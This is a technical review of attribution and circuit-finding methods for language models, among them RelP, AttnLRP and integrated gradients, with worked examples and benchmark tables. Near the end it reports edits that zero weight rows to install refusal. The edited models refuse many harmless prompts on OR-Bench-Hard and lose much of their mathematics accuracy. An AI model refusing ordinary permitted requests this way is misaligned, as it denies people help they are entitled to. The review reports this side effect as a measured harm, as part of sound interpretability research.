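$$\hat c_{\mathrm{AtP}}(n) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(n(x_{\text{patch}}) - n(x_{\text{original}})\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\Big], \qquad \hat c_{\mathrm{RelP}}(n) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(n(x_{\text{patch}}) - n(x_{\text{original}})\big)^{\top} \rho_n\Big] .$$

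Here $\mathcal{L}$ is a measure of the output, such as a difference between two logits, and the average runs over prompt pairs. The gradient and the coefficient $\rho_n$ come from the original prompt. Each method therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair.

A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the prompts and the output is sensitive to that difference, as *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) explains for attribution patching. Replacing the patch activation with zero makes the RelP score $-a\rho$, the component's ordinary relevance with the sign reversed. Single-prompt relevance is therefore a comparison with an activation of zero.

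For example, suppose a head writes 1 into one entry of the residual stream. A later neuron applies GELU to that entry and adds 10 times the result to the logit difference. The slope of GELU at 1 is 1.08 and the ratio of output to input is 0.84, so the gradient is 10.8 and the propagation coefficient is 8.4. The first three rows of the table show this head patched with different values. In the last row, the original value is −2, where the gradient is −0.85 and the coefficient is 0.23.

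| Head's output, original → patch | True change | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 0.5 | −5.0 | −5.4 | −4.2 |
| 1 → 0 | −8.4 | −10.8 | −8.4 |
| 1 → −1 | −10.0 | −21.7 | −16.8 |
| −2 → 2 | 20.0 | −3.4 | 0.9 |

The gradient is more accurate for the small change, and RelP is exact when the patch value is zero. Both overestimate the effect when the patch pushes the neuron below zero. In the last row, the neuron is almost off in the original run, so neither method can estimate how strongly the patch would turn it on, though RelP gets the sign right.

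The half rule involves a similar trade-off. Suppose a gated MLP multiplies two factors that both equal a component's output, which is 3. Patching the component to 0 lowers the product by 9. RelP estimates this change correctly, while the gradient estimate is 18. If only one factor depends on the component and the other stays at 3, the product still falls by 9, but now the gradient estimate is correct and RelP's is 4.5.

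### Where plain gradients fail

Normalization causes larger errors. Suppose the residual stream at one position is (5, 0) on the original prompt and (0, 5) on the patch prompt. RMSNorm divides both vectors by 3.54, so the first entry of its output falls from 1.41 to 0.

At (5, 0), however, the gradient of that output entry is zero for both inputs, because the scale cancels any increase in the first input and hardly responds to a tiny change in the second. Attribution patching therefore estimates no effect. RelP holds the scale constant and estimates −5/3.54, or −1.41. This estimate is exact because the two vectors have the same length. Prompts that differ by one name probably give vectors of similar length.

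The gradient works better when the patch changes only a small part of the vector. A single head usually writes a small part of the residual stream, whereas patching the stream itself replaces the entire vector. The first MLP is also difficult because it reads little more than the token's own vector, so its output can change greatly when the token changes, and every later layer reads that output. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found attribution patching unreliable for both the residual stream and the first MLP in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-410M.

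### The test on indirect object identification

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching on indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The patch prompt swaps the two names, so the correct answer becomes "John". The output measure is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the patch answer.

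They built 100 such pairs from three sentence templates and scored the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs. The table gives the Pearson correlation of each estimate with activation patching, where 1 is a perfect linear match. AtP stands for attribution patching.

| Model | MLP: AtP | RelP | Attention: AtP | RelP | Residual stream: AtP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
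| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

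RelP raises the average correlation across the eight models from 0.48 to 0.93 for MLP outputs and from 0.61 to 0.84 for the residual stream. The gain for attention outputs is smaller, from 0.82 to 0.91, and two-thirds of it comes from GPT-2 Large. In GPT-2 Small, RelP does slightly worse than plain gradients on attention outputs.

RelP's rules include constant attention, but these runs used no special rule for attention, so ordinary gradients passed through the softmax. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that a better rule might improve the attention results.

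RelP does worst on Qwen2-7B, by far the largest model. Qwen2-0.5B has the same kind of architecture and reaches at least 0.92 in every column, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the drop. One 7-billion-parameter model is too little evidence for a trend, but this result is a reason to check RelP against activation patching on any larger model.

Correlation also ignores scale, so an estimate that is half the true effect for every component would have a correlation of 1. A few components with very large effects can also dominate the correlation, and a bad estimate for the first MLP may be much of the reason it is only 0.006 in GPT-2 Large. The table is therefore better evidence for using RelP to choose candidates for patching than for trusting the size of any single score.

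### Correcting the gradient instead

Another approach keeps the gradient and adds a term for curvature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of attribution patching as

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta) ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the true effect, $\hat\Delta$ the estimate, $\delta$ the change in activation, $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure, and $\Phi$ a remainder. One extra backward pass per component gives the first term without computing all of $H$.

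The reliability score is the size of this term relative to the estimate, $|\delta^{\top}H\delta| / (2|\hat\Delta|)$. For the change from 1 to 0 in the GELU example, the correction moves the estimate from −10.8 to −9.6, closer to the true −8.4, and the score is 0.11. For the change from −2 to 2, the correction moves the estimate from −3.4 to −12.0, further from the true effect of +20. The score there is 2.5, well above the threshold of about 0.3 that Zhang and Wang use to flag components.

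The errors below are averages over the five components with the largest effects, given as a percentage of the range of true effects. For IOI on Llama 3.1 8B, a single correction reduced the error from 19.8% to 8.4%, and splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced it to 3.5%. On factual prompts, the five-step correction only reduced it from 53.2% to 48.7%. In GPT-2 on IOI, one head ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

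Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the network after the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. RelP modifies the backward pass through all the later layers, but Zhang and Wang left it out of their comparison because it works at a different granularity. It is therefore still unclear whether RelP or the curvature correction ranks components better. RelP is much easier to run on all components, because the curvature correction needs separate backward passes for each one. A user could rank components with RelP and patch the top ones directly.

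### From a ranking to a circuit

A ranking treats components separately, but researchers often want to know which small part of the model can perform a task. A circuit is a sparse subgraph of the model's computation that is responsible for a behavior. Its nodes are components, such as heads, neurons or learned features, and its edges show which nodes influence which others. The simplest way to find a circuit is to keep the nodes with scores above a threshold.

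To test a circuit $C$, researchers replace the activation of every node outside it with that node's average over a dataset. This is called mean ablation. Let $\mathcal{L}(C)$ be the output measure with only the circuit intact, $\mathcal{L}(M)$ the measure for the full model $M$, and $\mathcal{L}(\varnothing)$ the measure with every node ablated. Then

$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathcal{L}(C) - \mathcal{L}(\varnothing)}{\mathcal{L}(M) - \mathcal{L}(\varnothing)}, \qquad \mathrm{Completeness}(C) = \frac{\mathcal{L}(M \setminus C) - \mathcal{L}(\varnothing)}{\mathcal{L}(M) - \mathcal{L}(\varnothing)} .$$

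The second formula uses the logit difference with the circuit ablated and everything else kept. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the full model, 1 with everything ablated, 4 with only the circuit and 2 without it. The faithfulness is 3/4 and the completeness is 1/4. An ideal circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. A high completeness score means the rest of the model can still do the task, perhaps through backup components.

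#### Features and neurons in Pythia-70M

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP to find circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". The comparison prompt changes "secretaries" to "secretary". They used 300 samples to find the circuits and 100 others to test them.

The experiments tested two kinds of nodes, individual neurons and features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a trained dictionary that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few feature directions plus an error. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half.

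The comparison method was integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the patch activation and the original one. With 10 points, it handles curved functions better than a single gradient but needs 10 backward passes. RelP was about as faithful with one pass, and more faithful for neuron circuits and for feature circuits without the error terms of attention and MLP blocks.

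The feature circuits depended on the error terms of the residual-stream SAEs, which are hard to interpret. Removing these terms severely damaged performance, so the named features were not enough to produce the behavior by themselves. The evaluation also left the first third of each circuit intact, because early components often respond to specific words that may not appear in the test sentences.

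### Small circuits made of ordinary neurons

The Pythia result suggests that neurons are a poor unit for circuits, but the 1,500 "neurons" in Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' work were probably not MLP neurons in the usual sense, which are the entries before the MLP's second matrix. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues followed the procedure of earlier comparisons, which took the entries of the MLP's output vector, after that matrix. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that those comparisons used the wrong neurons, and it uses the entries before the matrix instead.

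The distinction matters because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages single neurons to have distinct roles. Nothing similar encourages the individual entries of the output vector to have distinct roles, so one contribution can be spread over many of them.

Arora and colleagues tested both units on Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of subject–verb agreement sentences. They used 300 prompt pairs per kind to find circuits and 40 to test them. With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits of output entries, but still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Using RelP eliminated that difference in size. About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. On Gemma 2 2B and 9B, circuits of MLP neurons were also much smaller than circuits of output entries,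 and close in size to circuits of SAE features.

These 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism. The nodes are MLP neurons, so the test ablates other MLP neurons and leaves the attention heads running. The task is also narrow, since the model only chooses between two forms of a verb. Using ordinary neurons still has a large practical advantage, because they require no trained dictionary and leave no error term.

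#### Working without a comparison prompt

Arora and colleagues also ranked neurons without the second prompt's activations, comparing each activation with zero instead. RelP then reduces to ordinary relevance. MLP neurons still gave the smallest circuits among the unlearned units, and RelP still beat integrated gradients. But the output measure was still the logit difference between the two verb forms, so the user had to know the rival answer.

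#### Scoring edges

To score an edge, Arora and colleagues calculate the share of the target neuron's activation that comes from the source neuron, then multiply it by the target's relevance. If the source contributes 3 to a target activation of 4 and the target has relevance 8, the edge scores 6. They block gradients through the MLPs in between, so that the score measures only direct influence, not influence through other neurons. When they started from the top 1,000 neurons, about 100,000 edges were enough for more than 80% faithfulness. RelP without this blocking did worse, and so did integrated gradients.

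#### Larger components

RelP's advantage was much smaller when the nodes were whole heads and MLPs. Arora and colleagues ran it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores a method by how far faithfulness departs from 1 as the circuit grows:

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - \mathrm{Faithfulness}(C_k)\big|\, dk .$$

Here $C_k$ contains a fraction $k$ of the model's edges, and lower scores are better. RelP averaged 0.08 over five tasks with Llama 3.1, the same as edge attribution patching, which applies plain gradients to edges. RelP did better on arithmetic and the harder science questions, and worse on the easier science questions and a multiple-choice task. These results give little reason to switch from plain gradients to RelP when searching over heads and whole MLPs.

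#### Tracing a two-step answer

Arora and colleagues next traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Earlier work on Claude Haiku had found such steps using learned features. This time they used no comparison prompt and explained the sum of the five highest logits. After excluding 12 neurons by hand, they kept those whose relevance was at least 0.5% of that sum.

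This left 257 neurons. From these, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling the neurons in five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the labels. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group led to capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. The neurons clearly influence the answer, but the neat diagram depends on people having selected fewer than a tenth of them.

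### Describing a circuit automatically

A list of 257 neurons is still hard to read and slow to sort by hand. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this work. It starts with RelP circuits for a set of prompts, groups neurons with similar roles, and uses language models to describe each group.

The grouping relies on two vectors per neuron and prompt. One records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other how much the neuron contributed to each of the top logits. ADAG computes the cosine similarity of two neurons' input vectors, $a$, and of their output vectors, $b$, setting negative similarities to zero. It combines the two with a harmonic mean,

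$$s = \frac{2ab}{a+b} ,$$

and averages $s$ over the prompts in which both neurons appear. If $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.1, an ordinary average gives 0.5 but the harmonic mean gives only 0.18. This keeps apart neurons that respond to the same words but have opposite effects on the answer. With 16 groups, at most 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite output effects, compared with 14% to 20% for standard clustering methods. The user still has to choose the number of groups.

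Using both vectors also avoids describing a neuron only by the word on which it is active. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained neuron activations well only in the first three layers. In the first layer, the neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position more than half the time.

One language model then writes candidate descriptions, and another uses each description to predict the numbers in the vectors. The score is the correlation between predicted and true values. On eight hand-made groups from the Texas circuit, automatic descriptions of inputs averaged 0.77 and a human expert's averaged 0.78. For outputs, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.81 and the expert's 0.65. The comparison favors the automatic descriptions because Arora and colleagues used the same score to pick the best of 20.

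On the full set of state-capital prompts, ADAG found groups that fitted the manual analysis. For the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a group labeled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most groups had little effect when removed alone.

Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a prompt that made the same model give dangerous advice about taking pills in 28% of 50 sampled answers. Setting one group of 13 neurons to zero raised the rate to 88%, which supports the group's label, "pills safety redirect". But the share of incoherent answers also rose, from 5% to 21%, so the group affects more than safety. The labels are best treated as hypotheses to test by intervention.

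### Different methods find different circuits

A circuit can pass an ablation test without being the only explanation of a behavior. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran RelP and edge attribution patching with integrated gradients on six tasks and five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared nodes divided by the number of distinct nodes in the two circuits combined.

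For the same task, the two methods' circuits overlapped by 0.23 when the nodes were heads and whole MLPs, and by 0.16 when they were neurons. With heads and whole MLPs as nodes, the integrated-gradients circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

Node size also affects what a circuit can explain. For each task, Li and Subramani collected the nodes that appeared in at least half of the single-prompt circuits. With RelP, this shared set covered a median of 78% of each prompt's heads and MLPs, but only 4.5% of its neurons. Heads and MLPs are thus stable across prompts but not specific to a task. Removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs lowered its accuracy by only 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, compared with 26.8 points for neurons.

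SAE features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons, which fits Arora and colleagues' finding that neurons can match learned features. However, Li and Subramani found that removing the neuron circuit for IOI did not lower IOI accuracy. A neuron circuit found by averaging over many prompts may therefore capture what those prompts share but miss most of what the model does on any one of them.

### Where matched pairs run out

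IOI and subject–verb agreement suit these methods because their prompts can be written from a template in which only one word changes. The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that their positions match one to one. If a change to the prompt also alters its tone or topic, components that respond to those differences can score highly too. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that closely matched pairs are much harder to write for natural text and for behavior that takes several steps.

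The method is also limited in the outputs it can compare. A logit difference works when the answers differ in a single token, such as "Mary" and "John" or "has" and "have". Two versions of a paragraph may diverge after a few words, after which the model is predicting different text in each. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues leave free-form generation and tasks without known comparison prompts to future work. Zero comparisons don't need a second prompt, but they bring back components that the model would need for any similar prompt.

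The evidence is also limited for larger models. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP directly with activation patching only in models of up to 7 billion parameters. ADAG's analyses extend to Qwen3 32B, but they examine how to group and describe neurons, not how well RelP predicts the effect of patching.

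## Testing whether the ranking is right

A high correlation between RelP and activation patching suggests that the scores of single components are about right. But most uses of a ranking involve many components at once, such as keeping the top few hundred or removing the bottom third, and the effects of single components don't simply add up. The ranking therefore also has to be tested as a whole, by removing components in order of relevance and recording how fast the output changes.

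### Removing parts in order of relevance

As in the evaluation of Layer-wise Target Propagation, the test compares two curves. The model's score should fall quickly when the most relevant parts go first and slowly when the least relevant parts go first. If $f(x_k)$ is the score after removing $k$ of $N$ parts, the area under a curve and the final result are

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} f(x_k), \qquad \Delta A = A_{\text{least first}} - A_{\text{most first}} .$$

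The state with every part removed is the same for both orders, so the sum leaves it out.

Suppose four tokens contribute 5, 3, 1 and −1 to a logit of 8. The table compares the correct ranking with one that swaps the top two tokens.

| Ranking | Removed first | None removed | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Most relevant | 8 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2.5 |
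| Correct | Least relevant | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Top two swapped | Most relevant | 8 | 5 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Top two swapped | Least relevant | 8 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 7 |

The correct ranking scores 7.5 − 2.5 = 5, and the swapped one scores 4. A reversed ranking would score −5, and random rankings average 0.

The score depends only on the order of the relevances, so a method that gave the first token a relevance of 500 would also score 5. Scores are in logits, so they are not comparable across models or datasets. Some researchers start from an empty input and restore the parts one by one. This produces the same two curves with their names swapped, so it adds no evidence.

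### AttnLRP's results on input tokens

Achtibat and colleagues ran this test on LLaMA 2-7B in 2024, removing a token by setting its whole embedding vector to zero. In one task, the model predicted the next word of a Wikipedia article from up to 512 tokens. In the other, it classified IMDb movie reviews with a final layer trained for that task. They used 4,000 samples for each task.

| Method | Wikipedia | IMDb |
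|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 10.93 | 2.50 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 9.79 | 1.61 |
| Constant-attention LRP | 7.85 | 1.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.05 | 1.23 |
| Input times gradient | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Random | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Attention rollout | −3.49 | −0.64 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. Its negative test scores mean that it tended to rank tokens backward. A version that weights the matrices by gradients came closest to matching AttnLRP on Wikipedia, but it gives only positive relevance scores and cannot rank MLP neurons.

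The comparison with constant-attention LRP measures the effect of the MLP rule as well as the attention rules, because that baseline also held the gate of each gated MLP constant. Adding AttnLRP's attention rules raised the Wikipedia score from 7.85 to 9.49. Adding the half rule for the gated MLP raised it further to 10.93, so almost half of the total gain came from the MLP rule.

The question-answering test on Mixtral 8x7B checks whether a method's most relevant token falls inside the marked answer, and it involves no removal. AttnLRP's top token did in 96% of cases, compared with 91% for gradient-weighted rollout and 50% for constant-attention LRP. Another measure compared all the positively scored tokens with the marked answer. On this measure, AttnLRP's overlap was 0.72, below the 0.83 of AtMan, a method that suppresses attention to each token in turn. AttnLRP was best at ranking a token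 from the answer first, but it also gave positive relevance to other words. That may be correct, since the annotation marks where the answer is, not which words the model used.

### Agreement with grammar

Arras and colleagues built a larger test of this kind from about 29,000 natural sentences, again using subject–verb agreement. The method explains the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, and the verb's subject should receive the most relevance. The score is 1 divided by the subject's rank, averaged over the sentences, so a subject in second place counts as 0.5.

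| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Constant-attention LRP | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| ALTI-Logit | not run | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Gradient size | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Random | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

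ALTI-Logit also splits the logit into contributions and holds attention weights constant, but it does not trace relevance back through the MLPs. It did best on both GPT-2 models, where AttnLRP came third, but AttnLRP was clearly best on both Llama models. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since the architectures have similar components. A result on GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence about Llama.

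The choice of measure can change which method scores best, too. Arras and colleagues also checked whether the subject alone received positive relevance. Gradient times input did best on this measure, at about chance level, and both LRP variants did worse than chance. But other words can legitimately support a verb form, so a method should not be penalized for giving them positive relevance. Annotation errors affect the scores as well. An earlier benchmark marked the wrong subject in some sentences, and ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on it with GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.81 on the corrected data.

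### Comparison with a learned ranking

Neither token test shows whether LRP ranks internal components well. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) tested LRP's rankings of attention heads and MLP blocks on 12 combinations of model and task from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They replaced the activations of components outside the circuit with activations from a second prompt, then measured the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grew.

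Their own method learns the ranking by gradient descent, using a trainable score for each component. At each training step, it picks a random number $k$, leaves roughly the top $k$ components unchanged and moves the others toward their activations on the second prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps favoring the original answer. Because $k$ varies, the same ranking has to work for both small and large circuits.

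The table gives averages on the benchmark's validation set:

| Method | Area under faithfulness curve | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

The large lead in the first column may be misleading. Faithfulness can exceed 1, so very high values at one circuit size can hide poor values at another. The area also depends mostly on large circuits, and even a random ranking scores about 0.25. Arora and colleagues therefore added compactness, which measures how often the circuit still favors the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits. On that measure, the learned ranking is only slightly ahead of integrated gradients and AttnLRP. It also has an advantage because it is trained on almost the same quantity that the benchmark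 measures.

RelP normally blocks gradients through the queries and keys. Letting ordinary gradients through raised its average only to 0.85, so AttnLRP's lead over RelP also seems to depend on halving relevance in the attention block. The effect of letting gradients through varied by model. On indirect object identification with GPT-2 Small, this modified RelP scored 1.41 and AttnLRP 1.40. With Llama 3.1 8B, the modified version scored 0.41, standard RelP 1.11 and AttnLRP 1.88.

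AttnLRP even did better than patching one component at a time. On the benchmark's test set, the learned ranking led AttnLRP by 0.74 and single-component patching by 0.92. Patching measures each component's separate effect exactly, but it can miss components that matter only in combination, so a ranking that agrees perfectly with patching may not be the best one for choosing a group of components.

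The learned ranking takes about as much compute as AttnLRP, with 500 backward passes per task. But it applies to a whole task and needs matched prompts and a suitable learning rate. LRP can rank components for a single prompt without training.

### An audit of weight rows

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested rankings of much smaller parts by setting individual rows of a model's weight matrices to zero. Zeroing a row also zeroes one output of one linear layer. Llama 3.1 8B has about 1.38 million such rows across its attention and MLP matrices. The edit requires no retraining or change to the code that runs the model, so any change in behavior comes from the choice of rows.

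They compared seven ways of choosing rows, which they call selectors:

- Random scores.
- Magnitude, the average absolute weight in the row.
- Wanda, which multiplies the absolute weights by the typical size of their inputs and adds up the products.
- Mean activation, the average absolute output of the row.
- LRP, using AttnLRP's rules.
- Integrated gradients with 16 steps.
- A consensus that averages a row's ranks under LRP and integrated gradients.

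All the selectors that need text used 128 short samples from WikiText-2. The test removed a given share of the rows, then measured perplexity on other WikiText-2 samples. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, and a value of 10 is equivalent to the uncertainty among 10 equally likely tokens. The intact Llama 3.1 8B has a perplexity of 10.6.

| Selector | Least important 5% removed | Least important 10% | Least important 30% | Most important 30% |
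|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,647 | 40,100 | 762,000 | 645,000 |
| Magnitude | 91,800 | 2,190,000 | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 |
| Wanda | 77,800 | 20,000 | 360,000 | 976,000 |
| Mean activation | 4,175 | 8,689 | 140,000 | 931,000 |
| LRP | 71 | 219 | 830 | 8,320,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 13 | 18 | 98 | 1,400,000 |
| Consensus | 13 | 16 | 66 | 1,540,000 |

LRP is far better than the four simple selectors at finding rows the model can do without, but on this model it is clearly worse than integrated gradients. Across the five models, LRP beat integrated gradients on Llama 3.2 1B and 3B and lost on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B. The consensus was best on four models and almost tied for best on Gemma.

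None of these rankings makes it safe to remove 30% of the rows. The intact Llama 3.1 8B averages 67% on eight standard tasks. With 30% of the rows removed, it averaged 38% using the integrated gradients ranking, 39% using the consensus and 29% using LRP, which was no better than removing rows at random (32%). With 10% removed, it still averaged about 58% using integrated gradients or the consensus.

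#### Reading the gap between the curves

Eswar and colleagues summarize each selector by subtracting the perplexity in the fourth column from that in the fifth. LRP ranks first by this measure, with a gap of about 8.3 million. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so any perplexity above that is worse than guessing at random. The difference between 1.4 million and 8.3 million therefore decides the ranking of the selectors, even though the models at both values are completely broken.

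Such values are noisy. In Gemma 3 12B, two random selections of 30% of the rows gave perplexities of about 3.2 billion and 148 million, while LRP's gap was 2.4 million. Dividing the two perplexities behind each gap is more sensible than subtracting them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio is about 23,000 for the consensus, 14,000 for integrated gradients, 10,000 for LRP and 7 for mean activation.

#### Choosing layers or choosing rows

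LRP and integrated gradients choose more rows from the early and middle layers, while magnitude and Wanda favor late ones. A method could do well just by choosing the right layers. Eswar and colleagues checked this by removing as many rows from each layer as the method did, but picking them at random. For integrated gradients, perplexity was 98 with its own rows and 1,301 with the random ones, so it also finds the right rows within a layer.

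Random rows chosen using LRP's layer counts gave 459, lower than the 830 for LRP's own rows. On this model and at this removal rate, LRP's advantage over the simple selectors therefore seems to come from its choice of layers. Eswar and colleagues compare both controls with the consensus, which gave 66, but do not discuss the lower figure for random rows.

Removing the rows that both LRP and integrated gradients ranked in their bottom 30% did little harm, with a perplexity of 10.7. Part of the reason is probably that this overlap contains fewer rows than either method's bottom 30%. Still, agreement between the two methods is a reasonable sign that a row is safe to remove.

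#### Why a stable ranking can be wrong

A ranking can stay nearly the same when the calibration text changes and still be wrong. Eswar and colleagues ranked the rows of Llama 3.1 8B with 8 text samples and again with 128, then correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.9998 for Wanda and 0.994 for mean activation, the two methods whose rankings destroyed the model, compared with 0.965 for integrated gradients and 0.913 for LRP.

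The magnitude selector is an extreme case of a stable but poor ranking. It uses no text, so its ranking never changes, yet using it gave a perplexity of over a million. Stability measures how much a score varies between samples, not whether the score measures the right thing. Average activation settles quickly because a row's typical output size is similar in most texts. Relevance settles more slowly because it also depends on what later layers do with the output, which varies more from text to text. A low correlation is a reason to add calibration samples, but the removal test is still needed when the correlation is high.

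### Installing refusal

A ranking can identify rows that matter for language in general and still fail for a specific behavior. Eswar and colleagues therefore tried to make chat models refuse more harmful requests by deleting the rows that favor compliance. They used pairs of similar harmful and benign prompts in five categories (hate, crime, adult, medical and legal), with 64 pairs for calibration:

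1. For each prompt, take the logits of tokens that typically open a refusal and subtract those of tokens that open a compliant answer.
2. Compute every row's relevance to this difference. Negative relevance means that the row favors compliance.
3. Average the negative part separately over harmful and benign prompts, and convert each average to a percentile within the row's layer.
4. Subtract the benign percentile from the harmful one, and subtract a penalty for rows that matter for ordinary text.
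5. Set the top-scoring rows to zero.

In symbols, a row's score is

$$S_i = \hat I_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \hat I_i^{\,\text{benign}} - \lambda\, \hat I_i^{\,\text{text}} ,$$

where each $\hat I$ is a percentile between 0 and 1 and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. For example, with $\lambda = 0.5$, a row with percentiles 0.95, 0.40 and 0.30 scores 0.40. A row that favors compliance equally on benign prompts, with percentiles 0.95, 0.95 and 0.30, scores −0.15 and stays in the model.

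On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, removing the rows chosen by LRP, integrated gradients or their consensus raised refusal of hate and crime prompts to between 82% and 95%. The unedited model refused 49% of the hate prompts. The edited model refused at most 8% of the matched benign prompts, and perplexity rose by only 2 to 4 points. Removing random rows gave refusal rates between 5% and 38% across the five categories. Choosing rows by mean activation lowered refusal in every category, for example from 49% to 12% on hate, probably because it removed active rows that support refusal.

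Of the top 1% of rows ranked by LRP, 78% belonged to the two matrices that feed the MLP neurons, so most of the edit amounts to switching off MLP neurons.

The side effects were large. The hate and crime edits lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 22 to 34 percentage points. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, refusal rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The edits for medical and legal prompts had to remove up to about 10% of the rows, which reduced GSM8K accuracy to zero. The ranking found rows that can produce refusal, but Eswar and colleagues label the edited models unfit for deployment.

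The refusal rates are also somewhat optimistic because each is the best of 36 combinations of $\lambda$ and the share of rows removed, and neighboring combinations were often 10 to 20 points lower. The ranking is also based on words that open a refusal, and the classifier that judged the answers is sensitive to the same words, so a model could pass just by beginning its answers like refusals. This is less likely, though still possible, given that the edits also raised refusal to between 76% and 98% on hate and crime prompts from SorryBench, a separate benchmark.

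#### The layer-matched control

As in the perplexity test, Eswar and colleagues removed as many rows from each layer as they had with LRP, but picked them at random. They did this three times for each category.

| Category | Rows removed | Refusal with LRP's rows | Refusal with random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% |
| Adult | 1% | 50% | 4% |
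| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% |

The choice of rows within a layer clearly matters here, unlike in LRP's perplexity result, but the size of the effect depends on the comparison. For hate, LRP's rows beat the control by 54 points but the unedited model by only about 32, because removing random rows made the model refuse less. The control also used the settings that worked best for LRP rather than its own best. Neither point comes close to explaining the whole difference.

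#### Two methods, mostly different rows

LRP and integrated gradients both installed refusal, but with mostly different rows. In every model and category, their top 1% sets overlapped by only 3% to 6%, measured as shared rows divided by all distinct rows in the two sets. About 6 to 11 of every 100 rows in one set were therefore also in the other. Two random sets of the same size would overlap by 0.5% on the same measure.

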